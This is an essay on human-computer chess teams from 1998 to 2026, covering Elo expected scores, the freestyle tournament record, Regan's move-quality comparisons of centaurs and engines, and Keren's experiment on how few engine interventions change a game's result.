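# Human-AI teams with unequal decision speeds: centaur chess and control of a mixed team

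## Chess engines, human-computer teams and three meanings of control

In chess, a centaur is a team of at least one person and at least one engine (a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves) playing one side of a game. Such teams have competed in public since 1998. They are an early and well-documented example of a person and a machine sharing a task in which the machine decides faster or more often than the person. Other examples are a driver supervising a self-steering car and a trader whose software places the orders. Chess is convenient for studying such teams because every game ends in a score and the game record preserves every move, so researchers can ask how the result depends on which partner made which decisions.

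### What an engine does

The basic design of chess engines was proposed before any engine played well. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces it to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 split the choice of a move into searching the tree of possible continuations and evaluating the positions reached.

Suppose an engine playing White can either take a pawn or castle. If it takes the pawn, Black has two replies, one leading to a position worth +3 to White and the other to one worth −2. If it castles, Black's replies lead to +1 and +0.5. Black will pick whatever is worst for White, so taking the pawn is worth −2 and castling is worth +0.5. The engine therefore castles. Programmers call this rule minimax.

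A real engine repeats the calculation many times, going one half-move (one turn by one side) deeper on each pass. The number of branches limits how deep a full search can go. White has 20 legal moves in the starting position, and middlegame positions usually offer many more. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that is among the strongest in the world, estimate that a program examining millions of positions a second would get no deeper than eight half-moves, maybe ten, if it had to cover everything. Their engine therefore discards most moves. It prunes branches that look poor, sometimes returning to them on a later pass, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and follows important moves such as checks further than the rest. At a depth of 50, version 15.1, which dates from 2022, considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average (the project has since reached version 18). Because it searches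 selectively, the engine can overlook a short forced checkmate that a full search would have found.

Chess engines once evaluated positions using rules that experts wrote by hand about chess concepts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the newer method, a neural network that the developers trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. In early tests, the network raised the engine's rating by more than 80 points.

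On Stockfish's current scale, an evaluation of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, but the developers fitted that scale to games Stockfish played against itself. A person who takes over a +1.0 position has different chances, so the evaluation can mislead when partners of unequal strength take turns.

### From ratings to expected scores

Chess players measure strength on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the expected score, which is the average result of a game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For player A with rating $R_A$ against player B with rating $R_B$, Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, writes it as

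$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

When a player rated 2400 faces one rated 2000, the exponent is −400/400, or −1. Since 10 to the power −1 is 0.1, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so they should score about 91 points over a hundred games. The weaker player's expected score is the remaining 0.09. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player 0.76, and equal ratings give each player 0.5.

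These are approximations. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, follows a slightly different curve and gives 0.92 for the same 400-point gap. In actual games, favourites have scored less than either figure. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, using data from before FIDE corrected its ratings in 2024, counted 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, in which the stronger players scored 88.2%.

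An expected score also differs from the chance of winning because it counts a draw as half a win. In Milvang's example, a 2500-rated player with the white pieces against a 2300-rated opponent wins 69.3% of games, draws 17.3% and loses 13.4%, for an expected score of about 0.78. A partner who turned half of those losses into draws would raise the team's expected score without winning any more games.

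Elo ratings only compare players within one pool of opponents. Stockfish 15.1 passed 4000 on some engine lists, and no human has reached 2900 on FIDE's, but the difference between those numbers is meaningless because engines and humans hardly ever play each other. Frequent draws also make differences in strength between top engines hard to measure. Stockfish's developers describe a match of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory, yet the score is only 58.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 60 Elo points. They say that accurate measurement at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games. No human partner will play that many, so a small human contribution to a top engine's play could be real but never show up in the results.

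### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess in 1998, the year after he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In advanced chess, each player may consult an engine during the game but makes the final decision on each move. At the first event, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5.

Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, dropped most of the restrictions. Organisers allowed any mix of people and engines, mostly playing over the internet: a grandmaster with one computer, a few amateurs running several engines, or an engine with nobody choosing its moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi consider freestyle different in kind from advanced chess. They read advanced chess as an attempt to fuse one person and one machine into a single decision-maker, and freestyle as coordination among members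 who stay distinct. They treat it as an empirical question whether advanced chess players ever achieved that fusion or just went on deciding alone with a computer at hand.

The name "freestyle" now also refers to a different game. FIDE (2026) uses "Freestyle Chess" for the game also known as Chess960 or Fischer Random, and agreed in January 2026 to a first official world championship under that title. ChessBase's *Freestyle Chess World Championship* (2026) explains that the pieces on the back rank start in a randomly generated order, subject to certain rules. The players are unaided humans. A search for recent freestyle results will mostly find this game, but the literature on human-computer teams still uses the word for the older, open format.

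### Three differences of speed

"The machine is faster" can refer to thinking time, to the number of decisions, or to the delay before anyone can correct a decision. A machine is faster in one of these senses but not another more often than one might expect.

Thinking time is the most familiar difference between human players and chess engines. FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player for a 60-move game when either player is rated 2400 or more, an average of two minutes a move. An engine that examines a million positions a second gets through 120 million in those two minutes. Similarly, a navigation app takes seconds to plan a route that takes a driver with a paper map several minutes.

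A partner that computes very quickly can still make few of a team's decisions. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) studies a game in which a player chooses almost every move and an engine may step in at most *n* times, with *n* as low as one, two or three. This limit is the engine's intervention budget. After each of the opponent's moves, the engine estimates how much better its own continuation would be than the player's, and it steps in only if the gain exceeds a threshold. If the team makes 60 moves and the engine chooses three, the engine's move share (its fraction of the team's decisions) is 5%. By this measure, the human is the fast partner, the one that decides more often, and the engine is the slow partner. In most mixed teams outside chess, the machine decides more often. For example, a thermostat may switch the heating on and off dozens of times a day while the householder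 adjusts the dial once a week.

The delay before a slow partner can correct a mistake also matters, but much less if the mistake can be undone. Tournament chess has no takebacks. If an engine plays a losing move and its human partner notices a second later, the team can't respond until its next turn, and by then the opponent may have taken the queen. If the rules let the human step in only on every tenth move, the damage can grow for much longer. Card payments involve a similar delay. The bank's software approves a charge at once, and a customer who reads the statement monthly may not discover a wrong charge until four weeks later. The bank can usually refund it, though, whereas the chess team can't take back its move.

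### Final say, influence and aims

A partner can control a team in three senses. It can have the final say, which is the right to accept or reject a decision before it takes effect. It can influence the outcome, and its influence is how much the result would change without it or with a different partner in its place. It can also choose the aims, which means deciding what the team is trying to achieve.

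Suppose a club player in an advanced chess game plays every move the engine recommends. The player has the final say, because no move counts until the player makes it on the board. But the team would play the same chess with another equally compliant person, and it would start to lose with a much weaker engine. The engine therefore has nearly all the influence over the moves. If a team captain decided before the round that a draw would be enough and chose cautious engine settings to match, then the captain set the team's aim without picking or approving a move.

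How much influence a partner has depends on what replaces that partner. If a player who follows the engine is replaced by one who ignores it and plays club-level moves, the result changes drastically. The compliant player therefore has a kind of unused influence, and anyone who wants to measure influence has to specify the replacement first.

An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's recommended or default decision, and it can improve or worsen the result. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is far better than its partner at a particular decision, human intervention has few opportunities to improve the choice and many to make it worse. They call this an "asymmetric error channel". The person may still contribute by setting objectives, selecting and arranging the tools, or handling exceptions. On this view, a stronger engine makes the final say over single moves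 less valuable but doesn't change the value of choosing the aims. This argument concerns opportunities for error, so data are needed to establish how often people make harmful overrides.

### Augmentation and synergy

A team can also be better or worse than its members, and here two standards are in use. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), distinguishes augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the team does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi put this into symbols. Let $P$ be performance on some measure, $H$ the human, $A$ the machine and $H+A$ the team:

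$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H),\, P(A)\}$$

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison needs three baselines. Against the same opponents, a person scores 0.30 alone, an engine scores 0.80 alone, and the two together score 0.70. Augmentation is +0.40 and synergy is −0.10. A study that tested only the person and the team would report a large success, even though the engine scores higher alone. Testing only the engine and the team can also mislead. If the person scores 0.80, the engine 0.30 and the team 0.70, the team easily beats the engine but does worse than the person alone.

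Most experiments on human-AI teams don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of the comparisons, under 9%, included such a test. Across the full set, teams outperformed unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, teams did worse than their better member, whether person or AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern (0.64 above the person, 0.23 below the better member) in an almost entirely different set of studies, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one sample.

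Results varied widely between experiments, though. Those in which the person and the AI divided the work tended to show more augmentation and synergy, although the analysis can't establish whether the division was the cause. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 study, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Experiments that test the AI alone may also differ from the rest in other ways.

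Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies, and only seven evaluated human-AI synergy or complementarity. Chess is unusually well suited to evaluating this because a person, an engine and a team can all play the same opponents under the same clock. Their scores must come from one pool, so a centaur's rating on one list cannot be meaningfully compared with an engine's rating on another. Freestyle tournaments that admitted unaided engines alongside centaurs put at least two of the three in the same event.

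## How human-computer chess teams performed from 1998 to 2026

In an advanced chess match both players have an engine, so the result can't show whether a team beats an engine playing alone. The freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008, which also admitted unaided engines, suggest that the best teams then had a modest edge over the best engines. That edge had mostly disappeared by 2013. People still disagree about whether the human partner then became unnecessary or harmful, and about what this history implies for other kinds of work.

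### The León matches, 1998–2002

Kasparov and Topalov played six games at León in June 1998. They could consult databases of past games only in games three and four, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Topalov won the first game. Kasparov then took two wins and a draw, and The Independent (1998) joked that he seemed to be listening to his programs less. He scored only half a point in the last two games, so the match finished 3–3. Kasparov won a blitz play-off without computers. Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, dismissed the match as futile and thought only the play-off produced decent chess.

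Shortly before León, Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 in an ordinary quickplay match, as Hartston reported in *Chess* (1998). The engines may have cancelled most of his advantage at León, because a strong player gains many points from opponents' oversights and an engine catches those before they are played. Kasparov said after León that an advanced chess game is over once somebody has a won position, presumably because a player with an engine rarely fails to win from there.

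Later data on unaided players fit this explanation. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) analysed about 700,000 positions from human tournaments of 2010–2012. In positions with the same evaluation, people scored 2–3% less when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's. The player to move has the first chance to blunder, and large mistakes were about frequent enough to account for the gap. Games between engines showed no such gap.

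The two Kasparov-Topalov matches are weak evidence, though. Kasparov won six of the ten games. If chance alone had decided which six, the probability that they included all four quickplay games would have been 1 in 14. The two matches also had different time limits, and people retell these results because the contrast is striking.

The series went on without Kasparov, who fell out with the organisers. In 1999 the Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand, using the engine Hiarcs, beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov 5–1, The Independent reported. Giving both players an engine evidently didn't always make a match close, although Anand might have won as easily without one. He won the next two events as well and lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. The organisers dropped the computers the following year. Advanced chess had had "a few fans and many critics", according to ChessBase's *A hand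 for Topalov*.

### The eight PAL/CSS tournaments

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, played online.

| Event | Winning team | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs from the United States |
| 2nd | Zor_champ | A team in the United Arab Emirates running Hydra |
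| 3rd | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, whose team included grandmaster Michal Krasenkow |
| 4th | Xakru | Jiri Dufek, Czechia |
| 5th | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, Denmark |
| 6th | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich |
| 7th | Ibermax | Anson Williams, England |
| 8th | Ultima | Eros Riccio, Italy |

About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier for the first event, which is the famous one. Nine reached the main section, where titled players and the leading computer teams joined them. The time control was 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Two versions of Hydra, a machine with special-purpose chess hardware, took part, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both went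 out before the quarter-finals, to general surprise.

Cramton and Stephen were club-level players, with US ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who played with computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports a suspicion that a hidden grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, had been helping them. Kasparov denied helping them.

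One team's run in one tournament can't show whether it won through good method or luck. The final contained three draws and one win, a score that two equally strong teams would often produce, though getting through a qualifier, a main section and two knockout rounds first is harder to put down to luck. Hydra, which had gone out early in 2005, won the next event. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes a last round in which the Hydra team held off a German centaur, Ciron. It's unclear how far people influenced Hydra's moves. In the same tournament, ZackS entered with the engine Deep Shredder and lost to a centaur, Wieslaw Niewiadomski. The notes in ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* present that game as a man with steady nerves against "the pure power of the machine".

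The sixth event allows a cleaner comparison because one entrant definitely played without human help. Mission Control, a 32-processor computer, won a qualifier of 112 entrants from 30 countries (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), then finished sixth in the ten-player final. Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). The computer therefore beat a large field of mostly ordinary teams but placed in the middle of the best ones. One would expect this if skilled people added something and average people added little or nothing, but each finalist played only nine games.

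Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that centaurs outperformed the best humans and the best machines alone in these tournaments. That is a fair description of most of the winners, but it is too strong as a controlled comparison, because hardware ranged from home computers to a 32-processor machine and organisers let teams conceal their members' identities. During the third event, ChessBase hinted that several teams had help from masters they hadn't named.

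### What the people did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. In each position they first drew up a shortlist of moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines. When one found a promising continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

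This directs the engine's search. An engine left alone selects which branches to examine, and in 2005 it often stopped before reaching the consequences of a plan, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. When a person plays a line forward on the board and restarts the engine from the new position, the engine can search further along that line. Cramton considered the ability to overcome the horizon effect one of the team's main strengths, along with knowing how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position.

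Their other strength was preparation. They had drawn the first game of the final with White because Dobrov met their opening well, so in the third game they switched to another line, the Sozin Attack. Stephen had tested it in hundreds of online games between engines. They chose a slightly less accurate move order because they guessed that Dobrov would answer it quickly and reach a position they had already analyzed. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game several months earlier. By then Dobrov had used several minutes of his hour, while they had two minutes more than they had started with because of the seconds added after each move.

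After the preparation ran out, the two amateurs overruled their engines at least once. On move 23, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved the queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his queen to carry out his only sensible plan. Four moves later, Fritz still rated Black's position as slightly better. By move 34, according to Stephen, almost any engine showed a forced win for White.

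The team used their final say, and it probably had some influence on the result, but one successful override doesn't show that their overrides helped on average. The same report describes an earlier match in which they couldn't work out a complicated position in time, chose a bad bishop move and were soon close to losing. In the next game they had the same opponent in trouble, but they argued about how to continue and lost their advantage. Cramton named very complex positions at a fast time limit as the team's main weakness.

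More time eases that problem, and correspondence chess allows days for a move. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who later reported on the freestyle events, won two correspondence games against Hydra in 2005 with his own engines to consult. The long thinking time favoured his side because running an engine for days brings diminishing returns, as each extra half-move of depth takes several times as much computing as a shallow one. A person can spend those days following particular plans to their end, discarding the failures and sending the engine back to the critical positions. Two games are a very small sample, and they don't show how well a person would do with ten seconds to decide.

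### Regan's comparison of teams and engines

Tournament results are too few to measure an edge of this size. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan judged the moves instead, because a hundred games yield only a hundred results but several thousand moves. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth had developed a model that estimates a player's strength from the quality of each move, regardless of who wins the game. A strong engine first evaluates all the reasonable moves in a position. The model then predicts how often a player of a given rating would choose each of them. The estimate for a set of games is the rating whose predictions best fit the moves played.

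Regan and colleagues applied this to 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS tournaments. To compare these with engines of the same period playing alone, they used 84 games from matches between seven of the strongest programs, which a testing group called CEGT had run on standard PCs. They also included 90 games played in 2013 in TCEC, an engine championship. They used Rybka 3 to evaluate every move. The ranges below extend two standard errors either side of the estimate.

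| Games | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

When all moves are counted, the freestyle finalists' estimated rating is 121 points higher than that of the engines of their day. Much of that lead depends on game length. The engines often played far beyond move 60, and excluding those late moves raises their estimated rating by 71 points but barely changes the freestyle estimate. The lead is then 56 points, give or take about 43. If these estimates behave like ordinary ratings, a 56-point lead means an expected score of 0.58, with an uncertainty range of 0.52 to 0.64.

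By 2013, engines alone were within 16 points of the old freestyle finalists, well inside the margin of error. Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams no longer had an advantage. By these figures, about five years of progress in software and hardware had made up most of the strength that people had added to the teams.

Even the 56 points are open to doubt, because many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, and a newer Rybka may have rated their moves too highly. Regan raised this problem about an older study of his that also used Rybka, and he repeated the comparison with Stockfish 4, a new engine that hadn't existed in its modern form when the tournaments took place. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan (2013) ranked 850 performances from all eight freestyle tournaments together with 849 computer performances from the same years. If the two groups were equally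 good, each would fill about half of the top places.

Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by average error per move. Regan attributed the second result to the CEGT games, which were better than those from other computer events. The CEGT engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move.

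The larger sample includes weak teams and engines that entered alone, so it should show a smaller human effect than the finals do. Even the finals included some unaided play, since Mission Control took part in the sixth. I think relying on the 121-point figure would overstate how well the teams did, but I don't consider the mixed re-study a refutation.

The best teams of 2007–08 were probably somewhat better than the best engines under similar conditions, but nobody has established by how much.

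### More forcing games

Regan and colleagues were more confident about a difference in style. To test whether people steered the games towards particular kinds of position, they needed a measure that didn't depend on how well anyone played. So they used the model to estimate how often the same imaginary player, rated 3050, would choose the engine's top move in each set of positions.

High average agreement means that the positions offered few reasonable moves. If the opponent has just captured a queen and only one move recaptures, nearly every strong player will make that move, so the predicted agreement is close to 100%. In a quiet position with six moves of almost equal value, strong players will often choose different moves, so the predicted agreement is lower.

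For the first 60 moves, the predicted agreement was 65.7% in the freestyle finals and 62.2% in the engine games of the same period. The two-standard-error ranges don't overlap. The 2013 engines were stronger than the earlier ones, but the predicted agreement in their games was only 58.9%, so greater strength doesn't explain why the freestyle games were more forcing. The order was the same when the predictions were for a hypothetical player rated 2500.

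The people in these teams had the final say, and they apparently used it to bring games to a critical point sooner than engines would have. This is good evidence that they still shaped the play, but not that they improved it, because a team can choose sharper positions without playing them any better. Some of the difference may also come from opening preparation like Stephen's, which aims for lines that require a series of accurate moves. The finding also complicates Regan's re-study. Players are more likely to agree with any strong engine in forcing positions, so part of the freestyle players' dominance on that measure may reflect the positions they reached.

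### Which human skills mattered

The winners' ordinary chess ratings varied widely. Nielsen, who won the fifth event alone with his computers, had an international rating of 2163, well below master level. He was a mathematician by training and spent most of his chess time on freestyle events and opening research for them. ChessBase noted that Cramton reached another final, in the eighth event, under a different name, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the 2005 win.

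Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared conventional, centaur and engine chess tournaments in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*. They found that engines took over the skills that win ordinary chess games, so those skills stopped giving players an advantage. Lasting differences between players came instead from how well each person worked with an engine, an ability that was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill.

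The negative relation may partly reflect who chose to enter. A grandmaster may enter a freestyle tournament out of curiosity, whereas a club player who enters is likely to be an enthusiast with good hardware and years of experience with engines. Entrants who were weaker at chess could then do better than stronger ones even if chess skill helped everybody a little. The tournament results can't show what would happen if someone assigned engines to players at random.

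### After 2008

Organisers held no freestyle event of comparable strength and prize money between 2008 and early 2014, when the server InfinityChess ran one. In a preliminary analysis, Regan and colleagues found that people still made the games more forcing. They saw no clear sign that the teams played better than the engines of the time.

In 2017 an engine, Zor, won InfinityChess's Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur finished third. Neither this tournament nor the 2005 one is enough on its own to rank centaurs and engines, but the two results point in the direction we would expect from Regan's estimates.

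Correspondence chess is now the main setting where strong players routinely combine their own judgement with engines. Players have plenty of time, the condition that had suited the human partner best in Nickel's games. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, written during the 2026 world championship match, reports that the vast majority of computer-assisted correspondence games end in draws, as do most games between engines. Drawing on a professional's experience, the article dates the shift towards draws to around 2014, when powerful computers became widely available and deeper analysis kept revealing ways for Black to equalise.

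Draws hide small differences between human-computer teams, just as they do between top engines. If 95 of every 100 games are drawn and the better player wins three and loses two, that player scores 50.5%, an advantage of between three and four Elo points. That lead would exceed twice its standard error only after about 2,000 games, while a tournament in which 15 players all meet once has 105 games.

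The draws are also ambiguous because both correspondence players are humans with engines, so a draw doesn't show how a team would do against an engine alone. The two people may add the same amount to their engines' play, or neither may add anything. Chess may also be a draw once play is good enough, in which case a better move often doesn't change the result.

### What the centaur record can decide

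Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010) that he had originally aimed to produce the highest level of chess ever played by combining human and machine. The 2005 freestyle tournament convinced him that process mattered most. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

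The economist Tyler Cowen applied the idea to the labour market in his book *Average Is Over* (2013), which used freestyle teams as a model for people who work well with intelligent machines. But he noted the same year that the teams' advantage over engines was becoming hard to detect and probably wouldn't last. As late as 2017, Kasparov said he was confident that a team with the right operator could outperform the best computers.

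Others think the example no longer held by then. The essayist Gwern Branwen and others hold that the human soon became a liability, because a person who overrules a much stronger engine will usually be wrong. This is close to the asymmetric error channel that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit treats the centaur years as one instance of a temporary stage. At first people are better than machines at a task, then for a while the combination beats either alone, and eventually the machine gains little from the person. On that account, Kasparov was right about 2005 but wrong to expect the advantage to last.

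Kulveit's description fits the chess record best, because human-computer teams had an advantage in 2007–08 that had disappeared or become very small by 2013. The record is much weaker evidence of how long such a period should last in other fields, where progress may be slower and the aims less fixed than checkmate.

Testing the stronger claim, that people make a modern engine worse, would require running the same engine on the same hardware with and without a human partner, over enough games to detect a difference despite the draws. Every override would also have to be recorded, because a team that scores the same as an engine might contain a person who never interferes, or one whose good and bad interventions cancel out. Mission Control's sixth place and Zor's victory don't provide this evidence, because the other teams had different engines, computers and preparation.

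Kasparov's claim about process is also hard to confirm. Cramton and Stephen had a careful method, and they beat stronger players who also had computers. But nobody gave Dobrov's team Cramton and Stephen's opening files, or had Cramton and Stephen play Dobrov's side of the match. Their win could reflect a better process, better preparation for one opponent, or some luck in the only decisive game of the final. The findings of Krakowski and colleagues support the broader point that working well with an engine is a separate skill, but they don't show that this skill still wins games against today's engines.

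Kasparov (2026) defends human judgement on other grounds in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*. He calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose a job to a machine. He accepts that AI carries serious risks, but regards many predictions of catastrophe as theatrical and wants democracies to offer a positive vision of it. He argues that people can have its benefits without giving up the habits of thought that make them capable citizens.

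Kasparov was more specific about the division of labour in an interview that summer. In the excerpts that Friedel (2026) published in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, Kasparov says that machines amplify both good and bad. In a Greek version, Skai's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, he estimates that about 95% of people's daily work is repetitive and therefore ideal for machines, but he denies that people can hand over every decision. As a moral example, he says that a machine can't decide whether the Bible or the Koran is the holier book. This is an argument that people should choose the aims, and it would hold even if no person could ever again improve an engine's move.

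## How many moves a partner needs to change the result

A partner who makes only a few of the team's moves can have a large influence or almost none, depending on which moves they are. In an experiment published in 2026, three engine moves per game raised a club-strength side's average score from 0.515 to 0.838 when the engine chose when to move, but only to about 0.55 when the timing was random.

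### Keren's experiment

In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) tested how much a cheat gains by consulting an engine a few times a game. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at an Elo rating of 1500, the level of a solid club player. White also had a helper, Stockfish at its maximum setting of 3190, which could replace White's move at most *n* times. Keren later revised the paper as *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Games, and the results below come from that version unless marked otherwise.

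Each average covers a million games, so its standard error is at most 0.0005. White scores slightly more than half without help because moving first is a small advantage.

| Interventions allowed | Random moments | Threshold rule | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 (preprint) | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 (preprint) | 0.838 | |
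| 5 | 0.585 | | |

Random interventions add little, presumably because in most positions the weaker player's move is nearly as good as the helper's, or the game is already decided. Some never happen because the game ends first. One random intervention does slightly worse than none, and the gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. This may be because a strong move can start a plan that a 1500-rated player can't continue, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

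The threshold rule needs an estimate of what each move is worth. Because Stockfish's evaluations are less reliable for weaker players, Keren used logged games to fit a correction for each move number, from the engine's expected score to the average result that followed. The rule then works like this:

1. After each move by Black, the program generates ten moves at White's level and averages the corrected scores of the resulting positions.
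2. It does the same with ten moves at the helper's level.
3. If the helper's average is higher by at least a threshold $T_1$, the helper steps in and plays the best of its own moves.
4. The process continues with a new threshold $T_2$ for the next intervention, and so on until the budget or the game runs out.

With a budget of one intervention, the best threshold was 0.205. The helper would hold back if White's moves averaged 0.48 and the helper's 0.60, a gap of 0.12, but would step in if the averages were 0.35 and 0.62, a gap of 0.27. With a budget of three, the best thresholds were 0.133, 0.147 and 0.193 for the first, second and third interventions. The helper can be less selective at first because it still has two interventions left, whereas using the last one gives up every later chance.

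By the Elo formula, White's score of 0.838 with a budget of three interventions corresponds to a rating advantage of about 285 points, compared with about 10 for the unaided score of 0.515. Three interventions make up 7.5% of White's moves in a 40-move game, but the actual share was often lower because only 44% of games with a budget of three used them all. Each additional intervention allowed raised the score by less, with gains of 0.141, 0.106 and 0.076.

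Finding the best three thresholds took more than a month on a 32-core server. To find the best four, Keren replaced the chess games with a simulation that drew pairs of evaluations, one for the weak move and one for the strong move, from logged games at the same move number. The simulation then added the average benefit that interventions with the same gap between evaluations had brought in earlier games. It ignores how one position leads to the next, but its best three thresholds scored nearly as well as the originals (0.835 against 0.838). Its best four scored 0.907 in actual engine games.

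### Acting now or waiting

A fixed threshold doesn't depend on how much of the game is left. A gain of 0.15 may be worth taking on move 50, when there might not be another chance, but not on move 12.

Keren's waiting rule uses the mathematician Richard Bellman's method for decisions made in sequence, which compares the value of acting now with the value of keeping the option. Let $V_k$ be the expected final score when the helper has $k$ interventions left and uses them well. Let $s_H$ be the position after the helper's move and $s_W$ the position after White's own move. The helper should step in when

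$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_{k-1}(s_H)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[V_k(s_W)\right]$$

Suppose the helper has one intervention left. Its move leads to an expected score of 0.64 and White's own move to 0.52 if no help follows either, so intervening gains 0.12 immediately. But if White plays its own move, the helper keeps the intervention for later. If that raises the expected score from 0.52 to 0.67, waiting is better, because 0.67 is more than 0.64. Later in the game, the helper's move might lead to 0.55 and White's to 0.35, or 0.45 with the intervention saved. The helper should then intervene, since even with the intervention saved, White's move leads to a lower score.

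With one intervention, this rule scored 0.705, compared with 0.656 for the threshold rule. Better timing of a single move therefore raised the score almost half as much as adding a second move under the threshold rule.

Further improvement may be possible. In the preprint, Keren tested an earlier waiting rule, which added up predicted gains in evaluation instead of comparing final scores. He split each game into two branches, with the helper stepping in the first time the rule was met in one branch and the second time in the other. Counting the better result of the two raised the average by only 0.018, and he concluded that the rule seldom missed a good moment. But the later rule beat the preprint's best score for one intervention, about 0.67, by more than 0.018. The test had compared only two moments per game, both chosen by the same rule, so it couldn't detect a better moment elsewhere.

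### The helper watched every position

Keren's helper seldom moved, but it was far stronger than its partner, and it examined every position and predicted its partner's move. His results therefore don't show that a slow or inattentive partner can control a game with three moves. For somebody who checks a fast machine three times a day, at fixed hours, the results in the random-moments column are a closer comparison. The player also didn't adjust its play for the helper, as a fast partner that anticipates a slow one might.

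The club player was also an engine, and human players waste more of their advantages. Keren compared his engine games with games on the website Lichess between people rated 1500–1520. When White reached a corrected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines went on to average 0.81 and the people 0.64. The average gap across the positions he compared was about 0.08. He therefore treats the engine results as an approximate upper bound and estimates that a person with one well-timed intervention would score about 0.63.

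I suspect even that is generous. In Keren's figures the gap widens from 0.02 in nearly level positions at move 15 to 0.17 in the best positions at move 30, and good interventions tend to produce large advantages. An experiment with human players would settle this, but Keren says it would be hard to organise because it needs so many games.

Language models can also be paired so that a checker inspects every step. They write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) had a small model write most of an answer and a model about twenty times larger write the tokens the small one was likely to get wrong. Over 7.6 million tokens of the large model's answers, the small model would have chosen a different token 10.8% of the time. Another model judged that fewer than half of those differences, 4.9% of all tokens, changed the meaning or reasoning of the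 sentence.

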